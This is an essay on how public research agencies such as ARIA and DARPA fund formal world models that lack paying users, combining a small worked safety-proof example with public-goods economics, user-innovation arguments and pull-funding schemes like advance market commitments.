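# Public research programmes that fund formal world models without a market

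## What a formal world model is and why it may find no buyer

A formal world model is a mathematical description of part of the physical or social world, exact enough for a computer to check proofs about it. It consists of a defined set of states, such as the loads on a power grid or the number of infected people in a city, and rules for how one state follows another. Engineers and scientists have long built mathematical models of such things, mostly to run simulations. A model fit for proof takes more work because every assumption must be written in a notation with exact meaning, and few organisations pay for that work. Public agencies have funded some of it. The Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) builds languages and software for formal world models. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has paid for related work on proofs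 about software and on pure mathematics.

Much of the recent interest in formal world models comes from AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their scheme has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate. None of these parts is specific to AI, and a very simple machine can show how they fit together.

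### From model to proof in one small example

A complete formal world model can be tiny. One example describes a machine whose stress level is always a whole number. The level starts at 0 and has no lower limit. At each step it rises by 1 with probability 0.1 or falls by 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of what happened before. If it ever reaches 5, the machine fails.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Suppose the specification for this machine is that its probability of ever failing, however long it runs, is at most 1 in 10,000. Establishing this by testing alone would be expensive, because an engineer would have to watch about 30,000 such machines without seeing a failure before claiming the limit with 95% confidence.

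A proof needs only one function, V(x) = 9^(x-5), where x is the stress level. V is never negative, and it equals 1 at the failure level. Its expected value also stays the same from step to step:

0.1 × 9^(x-4) + 0.9 × 9^(x-6) = (0.9 + 0.1) × 9^(x-5) = V(x)

If a huge number of identical machines run and each stops when it fails, the average of V over all of them stays at its starting value, V(0) = 9^-5. V is 1 for every failed machine and above zero for every other machine, so the share that fails can never exceed 9^-5. That is 1 in 59,049, or about 1.7 in 100,000, which is comfortably within the machine's limit.

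The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, never goes negative and never grows on average. Then the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Dividing V by its starting value gives the case above. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of functions that do the same job as V, for safety and for other properties.

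V is a proof certificate, meaning evidence that a system meets its specification in a given model, which a small trusted program can check. Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. Checking a certificate takes little effort, and Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code. Finding one is harder. The 9 in V is 0.9 divided by 0.1, but no calculation that simple produces a certificate for a national grid, and *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) identifies finding the certificate as the main practical difficulty of the method.

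### A valid proof about the wrong machine

Suppose the true probability of a rise is 0.2. A machine five steps from failure has the same chance of ever failing as a gambler with five coins has of ever going broke. *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) proves the well-known formula for this chance in an appendix. The formula gives (0.2/0.8)^5 = 4^-5, or 1 in 1,024. The real machine's chance of failure is therefore about ten times its limit. The proof about the machine is still correct, because it establishes that a machine with a rise probability of 0.1 is safe enough.

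Validation is the separate task of testing whether a model matches the part of the world it describes, which no proof can show. The stress level would be easy to validate. In 1,000 recorded steps, an engineer would expect about 100 rises if the model's probability of 0.1 is right and about 200 if the true probability is 0.2. Most real systems are harder to validate because their probabilities shift with the weather, the season or the operator on duty.

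Errors in the structure of a model can matter even more than errors in its numbers. Suppose the stress level cannot fall below 0, so a fall from 0 leaves it at 0. This seemingly small change makes the machine certain to fail eventually, after about 83,000 steps on average. A checker would reject V for the new model because V's expected value grows by 80% in a single step from level 0. If the modeller forgot to include the floor, the checker would accept V.

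One way to make a proof less fragile is to have it cover a range of values. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) constructs such certificates because people rarely know quantities such as failure rates precisely. In the example, replacing the 9 in V with 0.87/0.13 gives a certificate for every rise probability up to 0.13, with a risk of at most about 7.5 in 100,000, which still meets the limit. At 0.14 the machine itself exceeds the limit, so no valid certificate could show that it meets it.

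Another remedy is to keep monitoring the machine after it goes into service. Giacobbe and colleagues use a monitor that places imaginary bets against the certificate. For the stress level, the monitor could double its money at every rise and keep eight ninths of it at every fall. If the model is right, these bets gain nothing on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever multiplying the money by 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the true probability of a rise is 0.2, the monitor typically reaches that multiple in about a hundred steps and can then raise an alarm. An alarm after the fact is less useful than a correct model, and somebody has to be there to respond to it.

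The model itself may still be wrong, and that risk can easily be larger than the risk in the proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 99%. A proof that limits the risk to 1 in 10,000 adds little for someone who thinks the model has a 1% chance of being wrong.

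### The missing user

A formal world model needs somebody who cares whether a number in it is 0.1 or 0.2, has access to the machine it describes, and will measure again when the machine changes. A model lacks a user when no organisation needs it enough to pay for it, test it and keep it up to date.

Some formal world models already exist. Dalrymple and colleagues point to hand-built ones for aeroplane controllers and self-driving cars, where engineers know or control the operating environment. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann lists many other possible applications, including energy-system dispatch, clinical trials and risk assessment, and aims for uses worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once mature. If that figure is roughly right, it is odd that no grid operator has already commissioned such a model.

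Grid operators, though, have a workable substitute. They simulate a list of plausible faults, such as the loss of a large power station, and hold spare capacity in case the simulation misses something. A safety margin like this can make up for incomplete knowledge. In the stress example, a machine that fails at 7 instead of 5 would meet the 1-in-10,000 limit even with a rise probability of 0.2, so an owner who can strengthen the machine cheaply may never need to find out which probability is correct. An exact model becomes more worthwhile as the margin gets more expensive, and on a large grid the margin can be very expensive. But the operator also has to trust the model enough to run with less margin.

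A regulator, which doesn't run the system, can ask the company for test results and a written safety argument and have experienced staff judge them. Demanding a formal model would mean hiring people who can judge one. Insurers can set prices using claims records and catastrophe simulations. When those are poor, they can charge more, cap the payout or decline the business. Many policies also renew every year, so insurers can correct a pricing error at the next renewal.

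*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) is aimed mainly at AI developers, who may be the hardest users to supply. The paper notes that developers relied on independent testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It argues, surely correctly, that these methods cannot give a rigorous guarantee. But it also concedes that a robust specification of "harmful" advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, since the harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. Developers cannot buy such a model today.

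These users also depend on one another. Ammann points out that a proof is valuable only to the extent that others will act on it. A grid operator gains more from a certificate if the regulator accepts it in place of some spare capacity, or if the insurer lowers the premium. But the regulator and the insurer have little reason to learn to read certificates that nobody submits.

### How ARIA and DARPA pay for research

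A lack of orders would give an ordinary supplier reason to stop, but ARIA and DARPA can carry on because neither needs a customer at the start of a programme.

Both agencies give individual programme managers a lot of discretion. The economist Pierre Azoulay told MPs that programme managers at DARPA-like agencies have much more freedom to choose projects and assemble teams than traditional science funders allow (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate*, 2021). ARIA calls these people programme directors. In its policy statement, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the UK government envisaged giving them fixed terms of three to five years and the power to start and stop projects as evidence came in.

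Funding comes in stages. In the government statement's hypothetical example, a prospective manager gets £50,000 to spend three months on a proposal, then £20 million over five years if the proposal succeeds. According to the same statement, the American agencies quickly award small grants for three to nine months of work and follow up only a small fraction of them with larger sums. In practice, ARIA reviews its projects every quarter against agreed milestones. It reimburses researchers' costs and can change the budget or end the agreement if the work stalls.

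ARIA will also cover the full cost of a project, without requiring matching money from a company or anyone else. This is convenient for researchers, but it removes a crude test of whether anyone else wants the result. ARIA's *How we work* sets three conditions for a research area: it must matter greatly to society, be underexplored, and be ready for new people or money. The agency says it aligns research with viable paths to deployment, but a project can have such a path without having a buyer.

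Before ARIA existed, MPs urged that it serve a clear client, most likely a government department, as Civil Service World's *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’* reported. The UK government instead left ARIA free to work with several departments. DARPA can begin a programme without an order from the armed forces, but its purpose is national security and the Department of Defense is the likely buyer. Parallel Parliament records Azoulay's contrast between DARPA and ARPA-E, the American agency for energy research, which has to find users for its results among many companies with different interests. ARPA-E set up a special group to help technologies reach the market. Formal world models for grids, hospitals and insurers face a problem much more like ARPA-E's than DARPA's.

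The fixed terms of public programmes add another difficulty. Safeguarded AI runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, and Ammann lists how to maintain its open-source tools afterwards as one of the questions still to be settled.

### Three views of what public money can do

The public-goods view holds that formal world models and the tools for making them are useful to many people who are hard to charge, so the market supplies too few and the state should fund them. The missing-user view holds that grants cannot replace what users contribute, such as supplying data and noticing when the model is wrong, so funding without users produces models nobody relies on. The AI-supply view holds that AI systems are making models and proofs so much cheaper to produce that they will arrive with or without a public programme. The three views disagree on five questions.

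1. Why do the likely users not pay? They may want a model and hope that somebody else will fund it, as the public-goods view has it. They may also want it so little that they would ignore a free one. Or they may be waiting, quite sensibly, for the price to fall.

2. Which part of the work is expensive? AI can plainly help to write a model and search for a certificate like V. It is less clear that AI can cheaply find out whether the true probability is 0.1 or 0.2, which takes measurements from a real machine and the owner's permission to make them. The AI-supply view is strongest if writing and proving are the main cost, and the missing-user view if validation is.

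3. Can the users come later? Supporters of public funding expect good tools to attract users once they exist. The missing-user reply is that without a user the builders cannot know which details matter, and may leave out the floor at 0. If AI can produce a model on demand, there is little point in building a stock of them beforehand.

4. Would the result have happened anyway? Economists call the part that would not have happened without the public money its additionality. Ammann gives as a condition for any ARIA programme that its aim is unlikely to succeed without ARIA. Private spending on AI makes that condition harder to meet each year, at least for tools that AI companies want for themselves.

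5. Who looks after the model when the funding stops? A public-goods advocate can answer that the state should go on paying, as it does for maps and weather records. For the missing-user view, upkeep is the real test of whether a user exists. The AI-supply view expects automated upkeep at low cost, though somebody would still have to notice that the machine had changed.

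## The case for public funding of world models as public goods

On the public-goods view, each likely user of a formal world model is waiting for someone else to pay for it. Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem, which provides the best argument for public funding but also implies that the state should not fund every model.

### Two hundred users and no buyer

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to stop people who haven't paid from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A formal world model is non-rival, because a thousand engineers can run proofs on copies of the same file. Whether it is excludable is less clear. A company can put a model behind a licence and a password, but a model that regulators and outside experts have to inspect is hard to keep secret, and a competitor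 who has read it can write a similar one more cheaply.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of a loaf with what it is worth to them. All the users of a public good share the same unit, so the right comparison adds their benefits together. Society should provide more of the good as long as

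b₁ + b₂ + ... + bₙ > c

where each b is what one more unit is worth to one user, and c is what that unit costs.

Suppose a model of how electricity networks respond to faults costs £10m to build and is worth £100,000 to each of 200 organisations. Together they would gain £20m, or £10m after the cost of building it. None of them would build it alone, because the cost far exceeds the benefit to any one organisation. They could split the bill at £50,000 each, leaving each £50,000 better off. But an organisation that refuses to pay while the others go ahead gets the full £100,000 benefit for free. If enough of them refuse for this reason, the model won't get built. A government can get round this problem, known as free riding, by paying for the model out of taxes.

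Now suppose only 50 organisations would use the model. It is worth £5m in total and still costs £10m, so a government that built it would waste £5m. There is no market for the model in this case either, but this is not a market failure, because the model costs more than it is worth. The break-even point is 100 users, or somewhat more if the taxes that fund it also harm the economy.

Builders can use the same condition to decide when to stop adding detail. A refinement that costs £1m and is worth £6,000 to each of 200 users is worth making, because its total value is £1.2m. If it were worth £4,000 to each user, the total would be £800,000, which is less than the cost, and it would not be worth making.

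A company that can exclude non-payers may still be unable to recover the cost of a model that is worth building. If a model costs £10m and 200 customers value it at £100,000 each, the company can charge them £90,000 each and make a profit of £8m. Suppose instead that 8 organisations value it at £1m each, 42 at £150,000 and 150 at £38,000, which also adds up to £20m. The company would take £8m at a price of £1m, £7.5m at £150,000 (from 50 customers) and £7.6m at £38,000 (from all 200). No single price covers the cost, even though the model is worth twice as much. The company could try to charge each customer what the model is worth to them, but customers have good reason not to reveal that.

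### Why research is even harder to sell

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow applied this kind of reasoning to research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson argued that a company doing basic research captures only part of its value, because the results are often useful in fields where the company has no business. The company therefore spends less on research than would be best for society. Patents and secrecy help it capture more of the value, but they also stop others from using knowledge that costs nothing to share.

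Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that research is risky and that companies cannot easily insure themselves against its failure. He also pointed out that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

Formal world models fit this description well. A team might spend a year trying to describe how a battery fails, in a language precise enough for proofs, and find that the approach doesn't work. That finding could save other teams a year each, but none of them would pay for it. A single company has good reason to avoid such a project, but a government that funds hundreds of projects can accept losses on most of them.

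On this reasoning, Safeguarded AI looks like an attractive bet. The programme has £59m in funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Suppose its applications would produce benefits of £100m a year for ten years, less than Ammann aims for. If the programme raised the chance of those benefits by 10 percentage points, its expected value would be £100m before any discount for delay. But nobody has measured either the 10-point increase or the £100m a year.

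Nelson and Arrow explain why companies spend too little on research in general. They do not show that any particular project is worth its cost, and plenty of research that no company will fund is not worth funding. Their case for grants also depends on the grants paying for research that would not otherwise be done.

### A language nobody wants to learn first

A new modelling language may also have trouble attracting its first users, because it becomes more useful as more people write in it and can reuse one another's models and check one another's proofs. Suppose 200 organisations could adopt a language. Learning it costs each of them £50,000, and each gains £1,000 for every other organisation that uses it. If all 200 adopt it, each spends £50,000 and gains £199,000. But the first to adopt it gains nothing until others join. An organisation that looks only at the current number of users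 will want to join only once there are more than 50, so the number may stay at zero indefinitely.

A funder can fix this with £1.275m in subsidies. The first organisation to join needs £50,000 to be no worse off, the next needs £49,000, and so on down to £1,000 for the fiftieth. After that, nobody loses by joining, and once all 200 have joined, the language is worth nearly £30m to them after the cost of learning it. This may be the best argument for public funding in the field, because a modest sum spent early can have a large and lasting effect.

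This depends on the language being useful, though. If an organisation gains only £200 from each other user, it gains at most £39,800 even when everybody has joined. New users will then still need a subsidy, however many have already joined.

Ammann compares the boldest version of ARIA's language with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970, and with SQL, the query language developed for it. The comparison shows how valuable a shared notation can become. But Codd and the designers of SQL worked for IBM. American public money supported a competing relational database at Berkeley, but the main impetus came from IBM, whose customers already had a lot of data to store.

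### Telling free riding from lack of interest

A funder cannot easily tell 200 free riders from 50 real users, because in both cases there is no model and no buyer. It could ask organisations what a model would be worth to them, but Samuelson recognised that people who expect to be billed according to their answers will understate the value. A research agency is likely to meet people who expect the taxpayer to pay, and they have an incentive to overstate it.

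Conditional pledges are a better test of whether organisations value the model. The funder could ask each organisation to pledge £60,000, payable only if pledges reach £10m, so that nobody has to fear paying for a model that never appears. This would take 167 pledges. Each organisation may still hope that 167 others will sign, so if the appeal fails, the funder won't know whether organisations were free riding or weren't interested. If it succeeds, organisations value the model enough to pay for it themselves, and the grant is unnecessary.

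In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed a cleverer scheme. Every organisation states what the model is worth to it, and the model goes ahead if the total exceeds the cost, which they all share equally. An organisation whose answer changes the decision also pays for the net loss it causes the others. Suppose the other 199 organisations would lose £20,000 between them if the model went ahead. An organisation that values it at £100,000 gains £50,000 after its share of the cost, so its honest answer changes the decision. It pays the extra £20,000 and is still £30,000 better off. An organisation that values the model at only £60,000 would gain £10,000 after its share. It could change the decision by exaggerating, but it would then pay £20,000 for a gain of £10,000. Each organisation acting alone therefore does best by answering honestly. However, the scheme needs somebody with the power to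 bill all 200, including those with no use for the model, which a research agency lacks. Groups of organisations can also cheat the scheme by exaggerating together.

A more practical test is for the funder to build a small version of the model and offer it free to 20 of the 200 organisations, picked at random because volunteers will be unusually keen. A free rider will take the model if it is free, while an organisation with no use for it won't bother. If all 200 have a use for such a model, nearly all of the 20 should start using it. If only 50 do, the funder should expect about five users, and the chance of ten or more is about 1%.

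A free trial can still understate or overstate the model's value. The small version may leave out whatever would have made the full model useful. An organisation may also use a free model that is worth only £1,000 to it, when the case for funding assumed £100,000. The funder should therefore look at what organisations give up to use the model, such as their engineers' time. The model may need that help anyway to be any good.

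If many companies already pay consultants to build similar models separately, that is also evidence that they value them, and a shared model would save duplicated work. Some industries already have ways to share research costs. American electricity companies, for example, have pooled research money through the Electric Power Research Institute since the 1970s. If such an industry lacks a shared model, free riding is a less convincing explanation, and a funder should take more seriously the possibility that the companies don't want one.

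### Which parts are public goods

The modelling language and the proof checker are the closest to public goods. Any number of people can use them at once, and the language gets better as more people use it. A company could sell a proof checker, but keeping the checker secret would make it worth less, because a sceptical regulator will want to see how it works before relying on its results.

The case for publicly funding general models is mixed. A model of how a common type of transformer ages, or of how an infection spreads through a hospital, could be useful to hundreds of organisations, but a company could also charge for access and updates. Public money makes most sense when there are many small users, because five large ones can agree among themselves how to share the cost.

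A site-specific model, such as a model of one operator's substations, is close to a private good. The operator gets most of the benefit and may want to keep the model secret, because it shows where the network is weak. A blackout would also hurt other people, but a regulator can make the operator pay for blackouts, which gives the operator a reason to buy a model without a grant.

Ammann draws roughly the same line between tools and applications. Work on tools in Safeguarded AI is open-source or permissively licensed by default, while applications may have proprietary, sensitive or commercially valuable parts. Arrow and Nelson supply a reason to fund a few applications too, even though a strict public-goods view might seem to rule them out. The first hospital or grid operator to try a formal model finds out whether the method works, and everyone else learns this without paying for the trial.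 This reason gets weaker as more hospitals and grid operators try the method.

A modelling language also needs an organisation to maintain it, and ARIA has funded suitable organisations in other fields. In March 2026 it awarded Convergent Research two grants, of £15.4m and £7.7m, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March. Convergent sets up focused research organisations, which ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) describes as startup-like "public goods R&D organisations". The two teams ARIA selected work on neural interfaces and ecosystems. A third team, working on a modelling language, would fit that description at least as well, though both grants last only two or three years and a language needs maintenance for much longer.

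### Users and builders abroad

Organisations anywhere in the world can use an open model, whichever country pays for it. If 20 of the 200 organisations in the example are British, Britain spends £10m on a model worth £2m to its own organisations. The model is worth building for the world as a whole, but a government that counts only benefits at home should not build it alone. Every government can hope that another will pay, so the free-riding problem recurs between countries.

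The case for funding something that foreigners will use without paying is strongest for a language, because foreign users make it more valuable to British ones. In the earlier example, a language used only by 20 British organisations would be worth £19,000 to each, less than the £50,000 it costs to learn. With 180 foreign users as well, it would be worth £199,000 to each. Foreign use adds less to the value of a finished model, although a hospital in Australia might find an error that a British one had missed.

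The public argument about ARIA in 2026 was more about foreign recipients of its money than foreign users. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, by Amin and Wichers, reported on a joint investigation by Democracy for Sale and the Guardian. The investigation found that £52m of the £400m ARIA had allocated in two years had gone to nine firms based in the US and three US-headquartered firms that had set up British arms shortly before winning their deals. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said it was unclear how this met the agency's legal duty to benefit the UK. The economist Cecilia Rikap accused the government of using taxpayers' money to expand the power of American technology companies.

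ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, with contractual protections so that the benefits return. The 80% figure is consistent with ARIA's accounts, which report that 14.6% of its 2025–26 research awards by value went outside the UK. But that share is based on location, and part of the complaint is about ownership. Normal Computing, an American company, set up its British arm three weeks before its ARIA deal began, and that arm presumably counts as British.

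Amin and Wichers identify six of the twelve recipients. ARIA listed their awards in its *Procurement Pipeline* for July to September (2024), October to December (2024) and January to March (2025). The Activation Partners in the table are organisations that ARIA pays to help researchers with tasks such as engineering and starting companies. They must do the funded work in the UK.

| Recipient | Award | ARIA budget |
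|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9m | Activation Partners |
| Rain Neuromorphics | £8.7m | Scaling Compute |
| Fifty Years | £7.1m | Activation Partners |
| Normal Computing | £6.0m | Scaling Compute |
| CIC (Venture Café) | £5.4m | Activation Partners |
| Motif Neurotech | £4.7m | Precision Neurotechnologies |

None of these six awards, which total about £42.7m, came from Safeguarded AI. That leaves some £9m for the six recipients that Amin and Wichers do not identify. Part of that could have come from Safeguarded AI, which does pay American organisations. It awarded £4.0m to Obsidian Systems LLC and £3.2m to Ink & Switch LLC in July 2025, and £1.1m to the Topos Institute in September, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for that quarter. In April 2026 ARIA raised the Ink & Switch contract to £4.9m. That contract and Obsidian's now equal about 15% of the programme's £59m.

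The American company Galois is a borderline case. It first received £177,006 from Mathematics for Safe AI, the wider research area that includes Safeguarded AI. In June 2026 ARIA increased the contract to £3.4m. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for April to June lists the increase but does not name a programme.

How much this matters depends on what the money buys. An open-source proof checker written in New York is just as useful in Leeds as one written in Britain, so an agency that wants the best one has good reason to consider programmers outside Britain. Britain still loses something when the work is done abroad, because the people who know the tool best, and might start companies around it, live elsewhere.

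The critics have a stronger case when the result is proprietary. Amin and Wichers point out that ARIA normally takes neither shares nor intellectual property in the companies it funds. They understand that it does require a royalty on intellectual property that companies commercialise outside the UK, though how this works in practice is unclear. A royalty would raise little or nothing from a language that everybody can use for free, but it may be the main direct return British taxpayers get from a product that an American company sells around the world.

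## The case that money cannot replace users

Samuelson's condition takes the benefit to each user as given. On the missing-user view, that benefit depends on whether users took part in the work. Suppose the £10m model is worth £100,000 to each of 200 organisations if grid engineers helped design it, but only £10,000 to each if researchers designed it alone. The researchers' model is worth £2m in total, so a grant that pays for it wastes £8m.

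Users contribute requirements, error reports, validation data and a continuing reason to pay for upkeep. A funder can buy a substitute for each, but some substitutes are much better than others.

### Deciding what to leave out

Every model leaves out most of the world, and somebody has to decide what matters. For the machine with the stress level, somebody has to know that the level cannot fall below 0 and that the owner can accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of failure. People who run such a machine learn these things over years, often without writing them down.

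In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), the economist Eric von Hippel argues that users who innovate can make exactly what they want, whereas manufacturers often serve them badly. Users know their own needs and circumstances, and that knowledge is hard to pass on. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Innovation by Users*, American companies that needed lathes and milling machines built the first ones themselves, and von Hippel found in 1988 that users had developed about 80% of the most important innovations in scientific instruments. But scientists are unusually good at building instruments, and few hospital managers could write a formal model of their own wards.

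Von Hippel also describes how makers of custom computer chips got round this by giving customers design toolkits, so that each customer could do the part of the work that depended on its own needs. A supporter of ARIA could reasonably call a modelling language a toolkit of the same kind, although the chip makers' customers already wanted chips.

A funder that lacks users can pay for a pilot user. It might give a grid operator £200,000 for its engineers' time, and ARIA has funded application teams for much the same reason. But an operator spending somebody else's money has no reason to keep its list of requirements short. If each type of fault costs £200,000 to model, an operator that was paying might stop at five, while one that wasn't might ask for 40 and raise the cost from £1m to £8m. The funder can ask the operator to pay a share, but a share large enough to keep the list short may also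 be large enough to make the operator withdraw.

### Errors that appear only in use

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer once in every 10,000 uses. If 200 organisations each use it ten times a day, the error will appear about every five days. A red team paid by the funder has only about a 5% chance of finding it in 500 random trials. Red teams don't test at random, and should do much better on mistakes they can imagine. They will do worst on facts missing from the model, such as the floor at 0, because nothing in the file shows that they are missing.

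Experience with aircraft suggests that such omissions matter a lot. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that errors in systems already in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than in the code. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) points out that a proof covers a requirement completely but cannot guarantee that no requirement is missing.

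Users do not always report what they find, and an operator that discovers a weakness in its own network may correct its own copy of the model and tell nobody. Still, an operator that loses money whenever the model is wrong will notice the error and want it repaired, whereas a red team collects its fee whether or not anyone repairs it. A funder could attract more people to the search by paying a bounty for each confirmed error, but most of them would have only the model file and no access to the machine it describes.

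### Measurements from somebody else's machine

A funder can pay researchers to analyse data, but the data usually belong to somebody else. Suppose a certain fault occurs on each electricity network once every five years on average. Ten years of one operator's records will contain about two of these faults, far too few to estimate the rate. If 200 operators with similar networks pool their records, they will have about 400 faults, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. A research group without those records cannot make up for them with a larger grant.

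Benchmark tasks can partly substitute for users. A funder publishes a fixed set of data and questions, and teams compete to build the model that gives the most accurate answers. This is a cheap way to compare models that nobody uses yet. But a benchmark covers particular machines at a particular time. If the probability of a rise in stress is 0.1 on the machines in the benchmark and 0.2 on a worn machine, the worn machine's risk of failure will be underestimated by a factor of nearly 60, even with a model that has a perfect score. Teams will also tune their models to the benchmark if prizes depend on it.

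The funder could instead install its own sensors and publish new data every year. That would be an improvement, but it needs the owners' permission, and owners who get nothing from the model have little reason to renew that permission once the payments stop.

### A reason to go on paying

Upkeep looks like the easiest contribution to replace with money, because a funder can set up an endowment. If a modelling language and its proof checker cost £500,000 a year to maintain, an endowment earning 3% a year above inflation would have to hold about £16.7m. That is 28% of Safeguarded AI's £59m, a large share but perhaps not too much for a language that hundreds of organisations will use.

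The endowment would pay its staff whether or not anybody used the language, but they would have to guess which of many possible improvements mattered. A public funder can reasonably pay to maintain something that people use, but it is harder to defend paying indefinitely for something unused in case people start using it.

Dassault-Aviation, the French aircraft maker, has a more ordinary reason to maintain its proofs, which is that reusing them saves work. Moy and Ledinot describe its experimental use of formal verification on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Engineers had to show that abnormal inputs could not break the software's assumptions, which took about a person-month per release by hand. Setting up automated proofs took about as long, but engineers could then rerun them on later releases, with occasional help from a specialist when an algorithm changed. The company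 therefore saved nothing on a single release but would save about nine person-months over ten.

### What happened to DARPA's results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American public spending for Congress, has examined what happens to research without a ready buyer. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) examined transition, which is DARPA's word for when the armed forces, another agency or industry start using a research result. DARPA successfully completed 150 programmes between the fiscal years 2010 and 2014, but it defined and assessed transition so inconsistently that GAO could not give a reliable success rate.

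GAO also studied a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that contributed to successful transitions. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally evident when a programme began. The other two were working actively with likely users and achieving clearly defined technical goals, which GAO could observe only once the work was under way.

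Defense One's *GAO* (2015) gives an example of a programme with demand from the start. DARPA's RadioMap programme, which charts the use of radio frequencies, addressed a stated aim of the Department of Defense, and the Marine Corps was helping to test it. DARPA's competition for disaster-response robots had no such customer, although any agency might eventually benefit from the research. RadioMap also describes part of the world, so it is a closer parallel to formal world models than most military technology is, though nobody built it for proofs.

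The GAO review supports the view that money cannot replace users, but ten programmes are too few to rank causes with much confidence. Early demand may partly reflect that a technology was going to be useful anyway. DARPA's own sustained interest also ranked near the top of the causes, which suggests that a patient funder can do some of what a user does.

GAO recommended that DARPA assess its transition strategies regularly, train its programme managers better and share more technical data. The Department of Defense declined, arguing among other things that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each programme. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

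Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a 2001 study funded by DARPA, counted more than 120 products or technologies in fielded systems over forty years, with the rate rising to about five a year in the final decade. If DARPA was completing 30 programmes a year at the time, as it did from 2010 to 2014, that would be one product for every six programmes. That rate is respectable for radical research, but it gives little reason to assume that users will come along later.

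Many projects fail to transition even with a user in place. GAO assessed 44 completed projects in the Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program and found that half had reached acquisition programmes or other users. It concluded that a committed military user and mature technology at the start both help projects transition.

### The state as first customer

A government that accepts this argument can still spend money, but it should spend some of it on creating demand. Economists call grants for research "push" funding and payments for a finished product "pull" funding. In the simplest kind of pull funding, a public body buys the product for its own use. A health service that buys a model of how infections spread through its hospitals has to say what it wants, and it has the records to check whether the model is right.

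Britain began a scheme of this kind for AI in 2026. The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme opened its first competitions on 31 August with £100m, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). By 2 December, when ministers announced the first two contracts, it had grown to £180m. Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* explains that the government becomes an early customer for small British companies, which test their technology in real settings and keep the intellectual property. Companies that could not otherwise afford to take part can get upfront payments.

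LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reported that Arondite gets £3.1m to help the Ministry of Defence run AI systems in frontline conditions, and Doubleword gets £2m to help the government run leading AI models on British infrastructure. Each contract has a customer with a definite need, though neither contract buys a formal world model, and nor does the scheme as a whole. The Ministry of Defence wants to switch between AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, and Doubleword wants to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

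The scheme has committed less than 3% of its money in these two contracts, so it is much too early to judge it. The scheme may also be strengthening demand that already existed, since the armed forces were using Arondite's technology before the award. For formal world models, the government would first have to find a department that wanted one.

### Promising to pay for vaccines

An advance market commitment lets a government pay for demand without being the customer. Donors promise to subsidise purchases of a product if it meets a technical standard and the supplier keeps the price low. The best-known example concerns pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn.

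*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how the scheme worked. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. The projected need was 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply 30 million of them secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225m, as a subsidy on its early sales. GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply that amount in 2010. Tying the money to capacity stopped a company from building a small factory and slowly collecting the whole fund. The countries that received the vaccine also paid some money themselves.

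Three vaccines eventually qualified. More than 150 million children received one, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Companies might have supplied some of these vaccines without the commitment, so it may not account for all the lives saved. Kremer and colleagues compare the scheme with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, supported over a similar period without such a commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have had the pneumococcal vaccine. One other vaccine is a weak basis for comparison, and all three economists helped to design the scheme, but they acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. They also argue, plausibly, that the vaccines do so much good for their price that even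 a small chance of speeding up their adoption would justify the commitment.

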